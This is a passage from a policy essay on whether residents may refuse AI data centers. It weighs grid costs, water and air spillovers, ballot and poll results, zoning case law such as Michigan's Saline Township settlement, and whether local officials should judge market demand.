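Protection for ratepayers therefore has to come from the bodies that set the rules for the whole grid. On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to shield consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. According to Utility Dive, Joseph Bowring, head of Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its own bill and still raise everyone else's, because all customers buy capacity in the same auction. Bowring wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy from new ones in a separate auction, under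 15-year contracts that leave other customers with none of the risk.

Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) asks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, to confirm that PJM can make large data centers wait until the grid can serve them reliably. That would limit how fast data centers join the grid without deciding which town hosts them.

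FERC approved only part of PJM's plan to buy extra capacity because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). PJM had said the plan would work only if states protected their own retail customers (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). A national pledge can therefore depend on decisions by PJM, FERC and more than a dozen state or district regulators.

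### Rivers, aquifers and air

A data center that one town approves may use water that people downstream rely on. Most of the water a household uses returns to a river through the sewer. Akinade and colleagues report that evaporative cooling systems evaporate 70–90% of the water they use, compared with an average of about 12% for public water supplies. If such a system took 3.7 million gallons a day and evaporated 80% of it, the river would lose about 3 million gallons a day. The town might not find this problem in its own tests, because its water utility could still have plenty of capacity.

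The effect of a water withdrawal depends heavily on the river. Akinade and colleagues compare a withdrawal of 3.7 million gallons a day with the flow available in a drought, after leaving some water in the river. The withdrawal would take 0.05% of the available flow on the Missouri River and 104% on the Salt River in Arizona. Phoenix already uses more water than is sustainable by this measure. The city can import water from the Colorado River, but that moves the shortage to other users.

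A well can also lower the water level in an aquifer beyond the borders of the town that approved it, and neighbors may not notice until they have to deepen their own wells. Several data centers can together draw too much water even if each would be harmless alone. Akinade and colleagues note that regulators usually assess each project separately when issuing permits, and that no jurisdiction had a water permit specifically for data centers as of 2025.

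Effects outside the community complicate a local veto. If residents beside a large river refuse a data center and it moves to a desert city, the same cooling system could do far more harm there. A refusal by desert residents that sends the data center to the river could instead help people elsewhere. Residents usually object for reasons that have little to do with these wider effects.

Air pollution can travel even farther. When a data center draws power from the grid, a power plant, possibly in another state, has to produce more. Its exhaust can form fine particles hundreds of miles downwind. Coal plants in PJM generated 19% more power in 2025 than in 2024, while gas plants generated slightly less. Data centers were one reason, and higher gas prices were another. People living near those coal plants had no vote on any data center in Virginia. A town that insists on grid power instead of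 on-site turbines may protect its own air while adding to pollution somewhere else. Greenhouse gases have the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits them.

### Where refused projects go

Project Blue, a large data center proposed near Tucson, Arizona, continued after the city refused to annex its site. In June 2025, Pima County's supervisors approved the sale and rezoning of about 290 acres outside the city. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the data center could use city water. After large public protests, the city council unanimously refused on August 6. Beale then kept the site outside the city and switched to a closed-loop, air-cooled design that would need much less water. In December 2025, state regulators approved its contract to buy power from Tucson Electric Power, which also serves the city.

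The refusal protected Tucson's water supply, which was one of the main things residents wanted. But the project will still draw power from their electric utility, and the switch to air cooling probably increased the amount it will need. The city also lost the chance to set its own conditions in return for annexation. Tucson residents still had some influence through county elections, but they shared it with the other voters in Pima County.

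Linn County, Iowa, has adopted demanding rules for data centers, but county zoning applies only outside city limits, so a developer can avoid the rules by asking a small town to annex the land. That town may have a part-time council, no planning staff and a budget that one large taxpayer could transform. It would be negotiating with one of the world's richest companies over terms that affect people across the county.

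Moving a project isn't always harmful. A campus that moves from a suburb to an old industrial site far from homes may disturb fewer people. A developer may also have nowhere else to go, because few places can supply enough power soon. The bigger concern is that projects will move to wherever residents are least able to organize, whether or not the site suits a data center.

Nobody knows how often a canceled project moves elsewhere. Miklian's national inventory records whether projects started or were canceled, and Bahar and Wright's data include 52 canceled projects, but neither source tracks whether those projects were replaced at other sites. To tell whether a developer moved a project or was already pursuing several sites, researchers would need power requests and customer names, which utilities usually keep private.

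The effect of local vetoes depends on how many of the refused data centers are built elsewhere. If 100 refusals lead to 90 data centers in other towns, they mainly move the noise to those towns. If they lead to only 20, they also reduce total computing, demand for power and the benefits to users.

### Benefits spread over distant users

People can use an AI system almost anywhere, so very little of its value goes to the town that hosts the servers. Suppose a data center provides benefits worth $1 billion a year, spread evenly over 340 million Americans. Each person gains about $3, and a town of 10,000 people gains about $29,000 in total. If the data center also lowers the value of 200 nearby homes by $28,800 each, the town loses $5.8 million. The town's share of the benefits would take almost 200 years to make up for that loss.

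If a town refuses a data center and it opens in another state, residents still get their $3, so the service it provides gives them almost no reason to accept it. Local taxes and jobs do give them a reason, because the town gets those only if it hosts the data center. This reasoning makes sense for each town, but if every town follows it, the country may build too few data centers, or build them later and at greater cost.

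Developers take distant users into account because those users pay for the service. In the example, the developer's expected income would already include much of the $1 billion. If the project's value to users far exceeds the harm to its neighbors, the developer should be able to compensate the neighbors and still make a profit. Supporters who present users' benefits as a public interest on top of that profit may be counting the same money twice.

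Supporters of AI data centers argue that the United States must not let rival countries lead in AI infrastructure. If they are right, a data center could strengthen the country's position in ways that neither its users nor its owner pays for. AI could also harm the country. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would pause large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. A county board has neither the expertise nor much incentive to settle such questions. Even if the country needs more computing, that is usually a weak reason to build in a particular town, unless few other places could supply the power in time.

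## The argument that residents may refuse

The customers of a data center may gain far more than its neighbors lose, and the neighbors may still be entitled to turn it away. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Demand for a data center shows what buyers will pay for computing. It doesn't show what the neighbors lose, because they take no part in the sale.
2. People who have to live with a project's serious and lasting effects have a claim to help decide on it.
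3. Demand alone therefore doesn't settle whether to build the data center in that place.

The first premise holds because prices leave out externalities, such as a fall in the value of nearby homes. But the conclusion doesn't give the neighbors the last word, because a state agency could weigh their losses and approve the project anyway. Defenders of a local veto also have to show that residents are the right people to decide, and that a hearing or conditions on the project wouldn't protect them well enough. They usually give three reasons: a community should govern itself, residents know the harms best, and homeowners can't insure their main asset against a fall in value.

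### Self-government

Caltech LCSSP's *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026) calls it a basic principle of local self-government that residents have "a meaningful role" in deciding what gets built and on what terms. This argument holds even if residents are wrong about data centers. A town that prefers a field to $5 million a year in tax revenue hasn't made a mistake, any more than a family that turns down a good offer for its house.

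But the field usually has an owner, perhaps a farmer who hopes to retire on the sale, and neighbors who vote to keep their view don't pay the owner for the lost sale. American law has mostly favored the neighbors. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld zoning even though the landowner said it cut the value of its land by three-quarters. Also, an owner who bought the land at a farmland price didn't pay for the right to build a data center there.

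That answer is weaker once a developer has relied on valid permits, as Prologis says it did in Trenton, Ohio. The landowner's rights therefore mainly limit when a community may refuse, rather than whether it may.

A vote also depends partly on how many people stand to profit. Miklian cites research on local bans in New York State on fracking, a method of drilling for gas. Residents were more likely to win a ban when they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners in town could earn money from gas leases. Two towns facing the same harm might vote differently because more landowners in one of them could profit.

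A harder problem is that if living with the effects gives people a claim to decide, people outside the town or county can have that claim too. A household 500 feet from the generators has no vote if it is across the boundary, while one ten miles away but inside the boundary may have one. Electricity customers and AI users elsewhere also have a stake.

Defenders can reply that people's say should depend on how much they have at stake. At a hearing in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, Larry Shank told supervisors that a data center was literally going "in my backyard," according to Fortune (2026). Shank has more at stake than someone whose AI subscription might cost a little more. This is a good reason to give near neighbors more say, but town boundaries only roughly track who has the most at stake. In *Euclid*, the court allowed for cases where the general public interest would far outweigh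 the municipality's.

Future residents are also outsiders, in a sense. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers through a measure that later city councils can't overturn. One organizer told Governing that this would protect "current and future generations," while the Data Center Coalition said it signaled that the area was "closed for business." The ban protects residents if a developer wins over the council, but residents who later want a data center will need another public vote.

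### What residents know about the harms

Residents can supply facts that a developer's consultants miss, such as which wells run low in August or whose bedroom windows face the site. People who already live near a data center know even more. In Chandler, Arizona, residents' complaints about a hum led the city to require noise studies.

Much of what people say at hearings isn't local knowledge, though. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) analyzed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at local government meetings in 46 states. Residents in different places cited the same cases but told different versions of them.

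Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, identified 1,707 local meetings that discussed data centers and used a language model to classify the topics speakers raised. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities were among the most common, at about 25–40% each, while noise and traffic came up only about 10–15% of the time. Residents can judge noise at their homes better than anyone else can, but they have no special insight into regional electricity prices.

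People who have heard more about data centers are more worried about their effect on home energy costs. In January 2026, 38% of US adults said data centers were mostly bad for these costs and 6% said they were mostly good, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas*. The share saying mostly bad was 67% among those who had heard a lot about data centers and 42% among those who had heard a little. Better-informed people may be noticing a real problem, or people who dislike data centers may read more about them, and either could be true of people who don't live near one.

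Residents can also pass on what they know. If someone tells a county engineer about a failing well, the engineer can act on it. Local knowledge is a strong reason to hold a hearing early and to base the conditions of approval on what residents report. It justifies refusal only if their evidence shows that no condition would solve the problem.

According to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), residents in Georgia often first learn of a project from a zoning notice, so the hearing can come too late. The paper's proposals include earlier contact with residents, public meetings within a set distance of the site and standard deadlines for notice.

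### A loss that homeowners can't insure against

In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel explains local politics largely through home values. Most homeowners have much of their wealth in one house, so they can't spread their risk the way an investor in many companies can. They can insure the house against fire, but generally not against a loss in value from new industrial development nearby. Fischel argues that homeowners, whom he calls "homevoters," therefore watch local government closely and vote to protect the value of their homes.

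A mortgage makes the risk larger. Suppose a family buys a $400,000 house with $80,000 of its savings and borrows the rest. If a large data center lowers the price by 7.2%, as Schlauch and Greenhill estimate for homes within a mile, the family loses $28,800, or 36% of what it put in. The family also can't know beforehand whether its loss will be near that average. It might accept a guaranteed loss of 3% but vote against a one-in-ten chance of losing 30%, although the average loss is the same.

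Fischel's account also implies that homeowners should sometimes welcome a data center. If the tax revenue raises the value of homes farther from the site, most owners could gain by voting yes. Large majorities have voted no, so they may doubt the promised revenue or care about something other than house prices.

Even if home values don't explain most of the opposition, the owners who would lose money still need protection. But this reason for letting residents refuse doesn't cover renters, who have no house price to protect and may even benefit if they stay and rents fall. And if a developer credibly guaranteed the value of nearby homes, their owners would need some other reason to refuse.

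### Letting communities differ

The economist Charles Tiebout offered a reason to let towns make different choices. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), he argued that if many towns offer different mixes of taxes and services, people can move to the one that suits them best.

Suppose one town hosts data centers and cuts each household's taxes by $2,000 a year, while its neighbor refuses them. People who value quiet at more than $2,000 a year can live in the second town, and the rest can live in the first. Both groups do better than if the state made every town follow the same policy. This requires a right to refuse, because without it the second town couldn't promise to stay quiet.

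Tiebout's model assumes people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that one town's choice doesn't affect the others. Moving is a poor remedy for a family already living beside the site, because buyers will pay less for the house once they know about the project. A data center's effects on the grid also reach towns that refused to host one. Tiebout's argument works best for people choosing a town before anyone proposes a data center, and for effects such as noise that mostly stay local.

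The argument also depends on some towns accepting data centers. If nearly all of them refuse, people who would rather have lower taxes than keep data centers out have few places to live.

### Do hearings represent the public?

A board that listens only to the people who speak at local hearings can easily misjudge the public. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer matched people who spoke about new housing at planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. More than 60% of their comments opposed the housing and only about 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, 58% of voters statewide had chosen to keep a law that helps developers build affordable housing.

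Data center hearings might have the same problem. Rauh and colleagues found that where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking about data centers, the share of negative comments exceeded the share of positive ones by about 60 percentage points. Where only officials spoke, positive comments were ahead by almost 25 points. The data don't record speakers' ages or whether they own homes, but it matters more to a council whether the people who stayed home disagree with those who came.

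The local ballots of November 3, 2026, suggest that residents mostly agree on limiting data centers. Bonatesta (2026), writing for the election tracker Ballotpedia, reports that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 contests, while Miklian counts 42 of 42.

| Result | Bonatesta, for Ballotpedia | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restrictions approved | 25 | 26 |
| Advisory restrictions approved | 2 | 3 |
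| Measures favoring data centers rejected | 13 | 13 |
| Restrictions rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

The one exception in Ballotpedia's count is Harwood, North Dakota. Miklian includes only questions specifically about data centers, and Harwood's measure covered other large developments too. That leaves Miklian with one more binding restriction and one more advisory one than Ballotpedia. Neither explains the difference, but they probably searched for local measures in different ways.

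Harwood voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. This wasn't simply a vote for data centers, and the measure wouldn't have affected the Applied Digital data center that the city had already cleared the way for. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the requirements would be too expensive for a small city, while a supporter of the measure said the speed of the existing project had "blindsided" residents. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the measure's backers said an opposing campaign played a major role in its defeat.

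On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, sided with the developer of a data center already under construction. They allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the project, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. By mid-November, voters had favored limits in 46 of the year's 47 data center measures, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Clarksville's two measures bring the count to 46 of 49. McCauley notes that the Clarksville vote was about financing and did not directly decide whether to build.

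In Miklian's data, the restrictive side won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. Trenton, which voted heavily for Donald Trump, and Granville, Ohio, which favored Kamala Harris, both gave the restrictive side about 80%.

These places aren't a random sample. Residents often have to organize and collect signatures to get a question on the ballot, so a town content with its data center is unlikely to hold a vote. The results show that where there was a dispute, opponents at the hearings were not a small, unusual group, but not that nearly every American town would refuse a data center.

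### What polls add

National polls avoid this selection problem. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found 65% opposed, with fewer than one in five in favor.

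The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 49% of respondents opposed a local data center in February and March, 22 points below Gallup's figure from about the same time. The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did in the summer survey, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. Gallup also asked specifically about AI data centers. Opposition in Annenberg's own surveys rose to 61% in June and July, and this rise is easier to interpret than differences between pollsters.

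The people least likely to speak at hearings are no more supportive of data centers than other people. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income. Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%, while 57% of those 65 and older were opposed. Young adults are much less likely to own homes, so protecting house prices can't be their main reason.

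The objection from *Neighborhood Defenders* is therefore much weaker for data centers than for housing. It still matters when officials negotiate terms. Homeowners beside the site may want an earth bank and trees, while a renter across town would rather have lower bills. If a poll shows only that both oppose the project, the council still won't know which condition to ask for.

### Which objections count

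Some people object to noise, water use and lost farmland, which are local effects of the kind zoning exists to deal with. Others object because they fear what AI will do to jobs, privacy or human safety, and they would have those fears wherever the data center was built.

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to label 798 posts on the discussion site Reddit as for data centers, against them or neither, and then used software to group the 243 opposing posts by topic. The largest group, 104 posts (42.8%), was about the use of water, power and other resources. Another 83 (34.2%) were about secrecy and disputed approvals, 31 (12.8%) were about political opposition, including calls for a national pause, and 20 (8.2%) were about who would benefit and who would pay. The remaining five fit no group.

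These shares probably overstate concern about resources. The model was instructed to label any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health as "against," so such posts were easily included in the sample. The software also grouped the model's short explanations instead of the original posts. None of the four groups isolates objections to AI itself, since someone could support a pause because of electricity bills. Not all the posts came from people near a proposed site.

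Gallup's survey of opponents' reasons supports the same conclusion. Half mentioned the use of resources, and 14% gave negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a June poll in which 58.8% said they would think about higher energy or water prices if someone proposed a data center nearby. Only about 27% mentioned jobs, and about the same share mentioned tax revenue.

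People's stated reasons for opposing data centers may not be their real ones. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most opponents start out disliking AI, big technology companies and new construction, and find practical objections afterward. It points out that answering those objections wins over few people, and that power lines poll almost as badly as coal plants despite doing much less harm.

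Annenberg's results count against the part of this theory that concerns AI. Among frequent AI users, 29% expect AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet the two groups are about equally opposed to living near a data center, at 60% and 64%. If dislike of AI drove the opposition, that gap should be much larger. Opposition also rose by 12 points in about four months while views of AI barely changed. Distrust of large companies or of construction could still be important, since the survey didn't test either.

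### Refusing a data center because of AI

People who want to use zoning against AI can argue that they have few other ways to influence it. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A company can develop a new model without a town's permission, but it usually needs that permission to build a data center. Communities have also long refused some businesses, including casinos and bars, on moral grounds. Residents who think a company is building something dangerous may not want to host the company, even if another town will. Similarly, a person can turn down a job at a tobacco company knowing that someone else will take it.

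Critics can answer that casinos and bars bring customers to the neighborhood and change life there, whereas a data center's users are elsewhere. If AI destroys jobs or threatens human safety, the people next door to the servers suffer no more than anyone else, so they have no special claim to decide. Officials who may refuse a building because they dislike the lawful activity inside could also use that power against a newspaper's printing plant or an abortion clinic.

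Refusing a site may not slow AI development. The LessWrong essay argues that blocking construction in the United States would mostly move it abroad, and that putting large numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia would be more dangerous. It doesn't estimate how many projects would move. If enough places refused, though, the shortage of sites could slow AI development, which some opponents want.

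Voters do have other ways to influence AI policy, such as congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Ohio elected Sherrod Brown to the US Senate after a campaign in which data centers were a central issue (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

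The critics have the better case when a local board is judging one application, because its members have to apply the criteria in the zoning code and can't control what the chips will compute. Their case is less clear for a public vote, because voters don't have to give reasons and many have several. A resident can test an objection by imagining the same building, with the same fans, generators and power use, storing hospital records instead of running AI. If the objection disappears, it concerns AI rather than the land and is better addressed to a legislature that can regulate AI companies.

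### How far each reason goes

A right to refuse a data center needs the most justification, because residents who use it can prevent a landowner from selling and people far away from getting a service. The right to be heard needs the least, since officials still make the decision.

| Reason | To be heard | To set conditions | To refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Yes | Yes | Yes, until a developer has relied on valid permits, unless much larger outside interests are at stake |
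| Local knowledge | Yes, before officials decide | Yes, where residents' evidence supports the condition | Only if the evidence shows that no condition would work |
| Homeowners' uninsured losses | Yes | Yes, including protection against a loss | Only if nobody reliably covers the loss |
| Objections to AI itself | Yes | Rarely, because a land-use permit can't control what the chips compute | Weakly, through a public vote |

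Secrecy was the second most common complaint in the Reddit study. It mainly supports residents' right to be heard, because a council that kept a project quiet can publish the documents and hold a new hearing. Secrecy becomes a reason to refuse if the developer still won't disclose what residents need to judge the harm, such as the data center's peak water use.

Seventeen of the 27 restrictions in Ballotpedia's count were full or partial bans, and three were six-month moratoria. Some of the others gave residents control without ruling out every project. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, requires financial guarantees from hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives.

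Self-government can justify even a full ban, but the other local reasons depend on a project's size and site. They support a rule like Grove City's, where voters can consider where a large project would go and what its developer offers, much better than they support the proposal in Hollis, Maine. Hollis residents will vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium covering data centers of 2,500 square feet or more, including access roads and parking lots. Town officials lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet in November. A data center that small would be unlikely to lower home prices or strain the water supply, so the case for stopping it rests almost entirely on the town's right to take time to decide.

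## The argument that local officials should not judge market demand

Most reasons for letting residents refuse a data center concern its local effects, so they don't settle whether officials may refuse one because they expect too little demand. The argument against letting them do so depends on who knows most about demand and who pays if a forecast is wrong.

### Why investors may know more

The economic case goes back to Hayek, who argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are sailing half empty. Most of this knowledge never gets into statistics, so a planning board can't collect it.

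Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because someone finds a new use for it or a source of supply is lost. Users everywhere then economize on tin without needing to know why the price rose.

Demand for computing works in a similar way. The rent on a chip rises when customers want more computing, which makes more sites worth building, and falls when demand weakens, which leads developers to drop their weakest projects. A cloud company also knows how long its customers are waiting for chips, and a developer knows which substation has spare capacity, but a county board sees very little of this at a hearing.

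Investors also have a strong reason to forecast demand correctly, because they lose money if the building stands empty. If a board wrongly refuses a data center, the town never receives the tax revenue and nobody can prove that the project would have succeeded, so officials learn little from such mistakes.

The argument can hold even if investors forecast demand poorly, as long as officials forecast it no better. Investors can all be wrong at once, as in the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed and many went bankrupt. But much of that fiber later proved useful, so even an official who foresaw the crash would have had a poor reason to block the cables.

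The owner of an existing data center also has a motive to mislead officials about demand. It gains if the county keeps competitors out, and it can tell officials at a hearing that the market is saturated. If they believe this, they may protect the company's excess profits while trying to serve the public.

Hayek's reasoning applies only partly here. He was arguing against a single board directing a whole economy, which is very different from a county rejecting one data center. He also noted that prices carry less information when they are rigid, and regulators set the price of grid power. Finally, he wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot," and when the issue is noise, that person is the neighbor.

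### What the argument rules out

The argument applies only when officials refuse a quiet data center on a suitable site because they expect it to stand empty. They could still enforce rules about harm, such as noise limits.

Some objections could be about either market demand or local effects. "We have enough data centers" may mean that another one would find no customers, or that it would take the county's last industrial land. One test is whether a signed 15-year lease for the whole building would satisfy the person objecting. If it would, the objection is about demand.

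### The landowner's right to build

Another version of the argument relies on property rights instead of skill at forecasting demand. In May 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, approved Project Stratos, a 40,000-acre data center project, despite protests from hundreds of residents. Commissioner Tyler Vincent said that "everybody has property rights" and can do what they like with their land, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026).

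On this view, landowners have the right to make a foolish investment, even if officials could forecast demand perfectly. A farmer doesn't have to prove that the county needs more corn, so a landowner shouldn't have to prove that the county needs more computing.

Vincent's wording goes too far, since a right to use land has never included a right to do anything to the neighbors. Reason answers this by arguing that data centers are among the least harmful land uses, with little noise or exhaust. That fits a small colocation building much better than a hyperscale campus, since Schlauch and Greenhill found that home prices fell within a mile of large sites. The property-rights argument is also weaker if the project needs new power lines that other customers help pay for, because the owner is then using more than their own land and money.

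### What courts let officials consider

American courts don't follow the argument consistently. California gives cities a lot of room to judge demand. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Hernandez v. City of Hanford* (2007). Hanford banned furniture sales in a newer shopping district to protect the furniture stores in its downtown, but it let department stores of at least 50,000 square feet use up to 2,500 square feet for furniture. The owners of a smaller store in the district sued, saying that the city was regulating competition and treating them unfairly.

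The city won on both points. The court held that a city may deliberately limit competition if its main aim is a public one, such as keeping a downtown alive, but not simply to favor one business or keep out an unpopular one. These aims can be hard to tell apart in practice. Downtown furniture sellers, whose number had grown from five to 13 between 1989 and 2003, lobbied for the restriction, so the same rule served both a public purpose and the incumbents.

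The court also endorsed two earlier decisions in which officials had judged demand directly. In *Van Sicklen v. Browne* (1971), a city refused a permit for a gas station partly because the area already had plenty of them and there was no "demonstrated need" for another. In *Ensign Bickford* (1977), the city of Livermore kept a shopping center off one site because it thought the local population could support only one center, and it wanted that center elsewhere.

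These cases are less useful to a council that wants to refuse a data center. Cities worry about surplus shops because empty ones can cause a whole street to decline. Data centers compete for customers who are mostly far away, so a surplus of computing would not empty the local downtown. A California city could more plausibly argue that data centers already occupy too much of its industrial land, which is close to the reasoning about gas stations.

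Other courts have been less willing to let zoning settle questions of competition. In *Sun-Brite Car Wash v. Board of Zoning and Appeals* (1987), New York's highest court held that zoning laws don't protect businesses from competition, so a car wash that feared only losing business couldn't challenge the approval of a rival. The ruling limits the grounds on which competitors can sue but doesn't restrict what officials may consider.

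Augusta Township, Michigan, had no mobile-home parks, and its planner testified that it "did not need" one. In *English v. Augusta Township*, Judge Shepherd (1994) wrote for a Michigan appeals court that disagreed, citing inquiries from developers the township had turned away as evidence of need. The court treated need and demand as much the same thing, and gave the developers' inquiries more weight than the planner's testimony.

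### Towns that must make room

Augusta Township lost under a rule against exclusionary zoning (keeping a lawful land use out of a whole municipality). Such rules limit a local veto even when officials say nothing about demand. Pennsylvania and Michigan both have such a rule, but they treat the need for a land use very differently.

In Pennsylvania, a developer who challenges a total ban doesn't have to show that anyone needs the project. In *Exton Quarries v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1967), the state's supreme court struck down a township's ban on quarries. In *Beaver Gasoline v. Osborne Borough* (1971), it required a borough to justify its ban on gas stations. A municipality can still win, but it has the burden of proving that the ban protects public health or safety.

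A challenger who defeats a ban usually gets to build on its own site, so a township that bans data centers everywhere may end up with one in a place it would never have chosen. Picking a suitable district and writing strict noise and setback rules for it is safer, which may be why places such as Upper Merion Township adopted rules instead of a ban. Municipalities that plan together can also divide up land uses, so that one takes the data centers and another takes the quarry.

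Michigan law makes demand part of the test for whether a municipality can ban a land use. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) bars zoning that totally prohibits a land use where there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the municipality or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the municipality has no appropriate place for it. Michigan has had a version of this rule since 1978, originally to address mobile-home parks, which many local governments had effectively kept out, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026).

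No court has decided what "demonstrated need" means for a hyperscale data center. If developers' inquiries are enough, as they were in Augusta Township, almost any serious application would prove need, and the requirement would have little effect. But the Citizens Research Council points out that a data center hundreds of miles away can serve local users just as well, so a developer might struggle to show that Michigan needs one. Judges have disagreed about need even for mobile homes. In a case from Putnam Township, Donofrio (2008), dissenting in part, would have overturned a finding of exclusionary zoning because the landowners had not proved need.

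Local officials get more cautious advice than this uncertainty might suggest. The Michigan Townships Association's *Data Center Zoning Consideration* (2026) says it is generally illegal for them to ban data centers simply because they don't want them. In Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026), Catherine Mullhaupt of the same association calls the idea that a municipality can ban data centers a common misconception. Small townships can rarely afford the litigation needed to find out whether the association is right.

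### Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, faced this problem in 2025. The developer Related Digital wanted to build the Stargate campus that OpenAI and Oracle will use on about 250 acres of a 575-acre site. On September 10 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the farmland. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department wasn't prepared for it.

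Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. The township's code included an industrial category that would allow a data center, but the township had zoned no land for it. The complaint called the category "mere window dressing," according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The situation strongly resembled that of Augusta Township, which had set aside 96 acres for mobile homes beside a toxic-waste landfill, mostly on a farm whose owner had no plans to sell.

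The Sun Times News reports that a lawyer told residents the developer only had to show need in the surrounding area, which might include all of Washtenaw County. The township's attorneys also warned that the landowners could add a claim for damages. After a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle. Supervisor James Marion voted no and said the township would deal with a loss in court if it happened.

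The settlement became a court judgment on October 15. It limits noise to 55 decibels, bars the use of water for cooling, prevents later expansion and requires a fund for decommissioning. Planet Detroit puts the one-time payments at $14 million, including $8 million for fire services, though later reports give lower totals. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils." He also said one industrial site could protect the township from similar lawsuits.

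Residents kept objecting. In January 2026 the board changed the zoning map to match the judgment, in a way that residents said blocked a referendum, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). Related Digital said the board had only recorded what the court had already approved. Construction began in June.

The officials' stated reasons for refusing were about land and fire protection, not demand for AI. The developer had to raise demand because Michigan's rule requires it. The argument that officials should not forecast demand would therefore have given the board no reason to change its vote. But if demand can help a developer overturn a township's refusal, the township should at least be able to dispute it. Because the case settled, no judge heard that dispute.

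### Hospitals as a test of official forecasts

American health care has decades of evidence on what happens when officials judge demand. Under a certificate-of-need law, anyone who wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy expensive equipment for it must first convince a state agency that the area needs the addition. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pushed other states to follow in 1974 and dropped the federal requirement in 1986, but most states kept some version of the law.

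Supporters of certificate-of-need laws expected them to save money by preventing surplus beds, which hospitals would otherwise fill with patients who didn't need to be there. In *Certificate-of-Need Laws in Healthcare* (2024), a review of the research, the economist Matthew Mitchell concludes that the laws mostly failed. On balance, studies associate them with higher spending and less access to care, with no gain in quality. Existing hospitals can often object to a newcomer's application, a problem that critics of official forecasts would expect.

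Mitchell is a longtime critic of the laws. Conover and Bailey were more cautious in *Certificate of Need Laws* (2020), judging that research had not settled how the laws affect spending, health or access. They calculated that the costs somewhat exceeded the benefits. The effects are hard to isolate because states that kept these laws differ in other ways from those that repealed them. Neither review gives much support to the idea that officials can forecast demand well, even with specialist staff and years of practice, and a part-time township board would probably do worse.

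The comparison with hospitals is a much weaker guide to the harm done by refusing a project. Blocking a hospital can leave local people without care because patients need one nearby, but residents of a town that blocks a data center can still use AI systems that run elsewhere. The original problem was also different, because insurers paid most hospital bills and patients had little reason to turn down care they didn't need, whereas companies that rent chips pay for them. The studies measure the effects of laws about need, so they are not evidence against a hospital's fire code or a data center's noise limit.

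### Losses that investors don't bear

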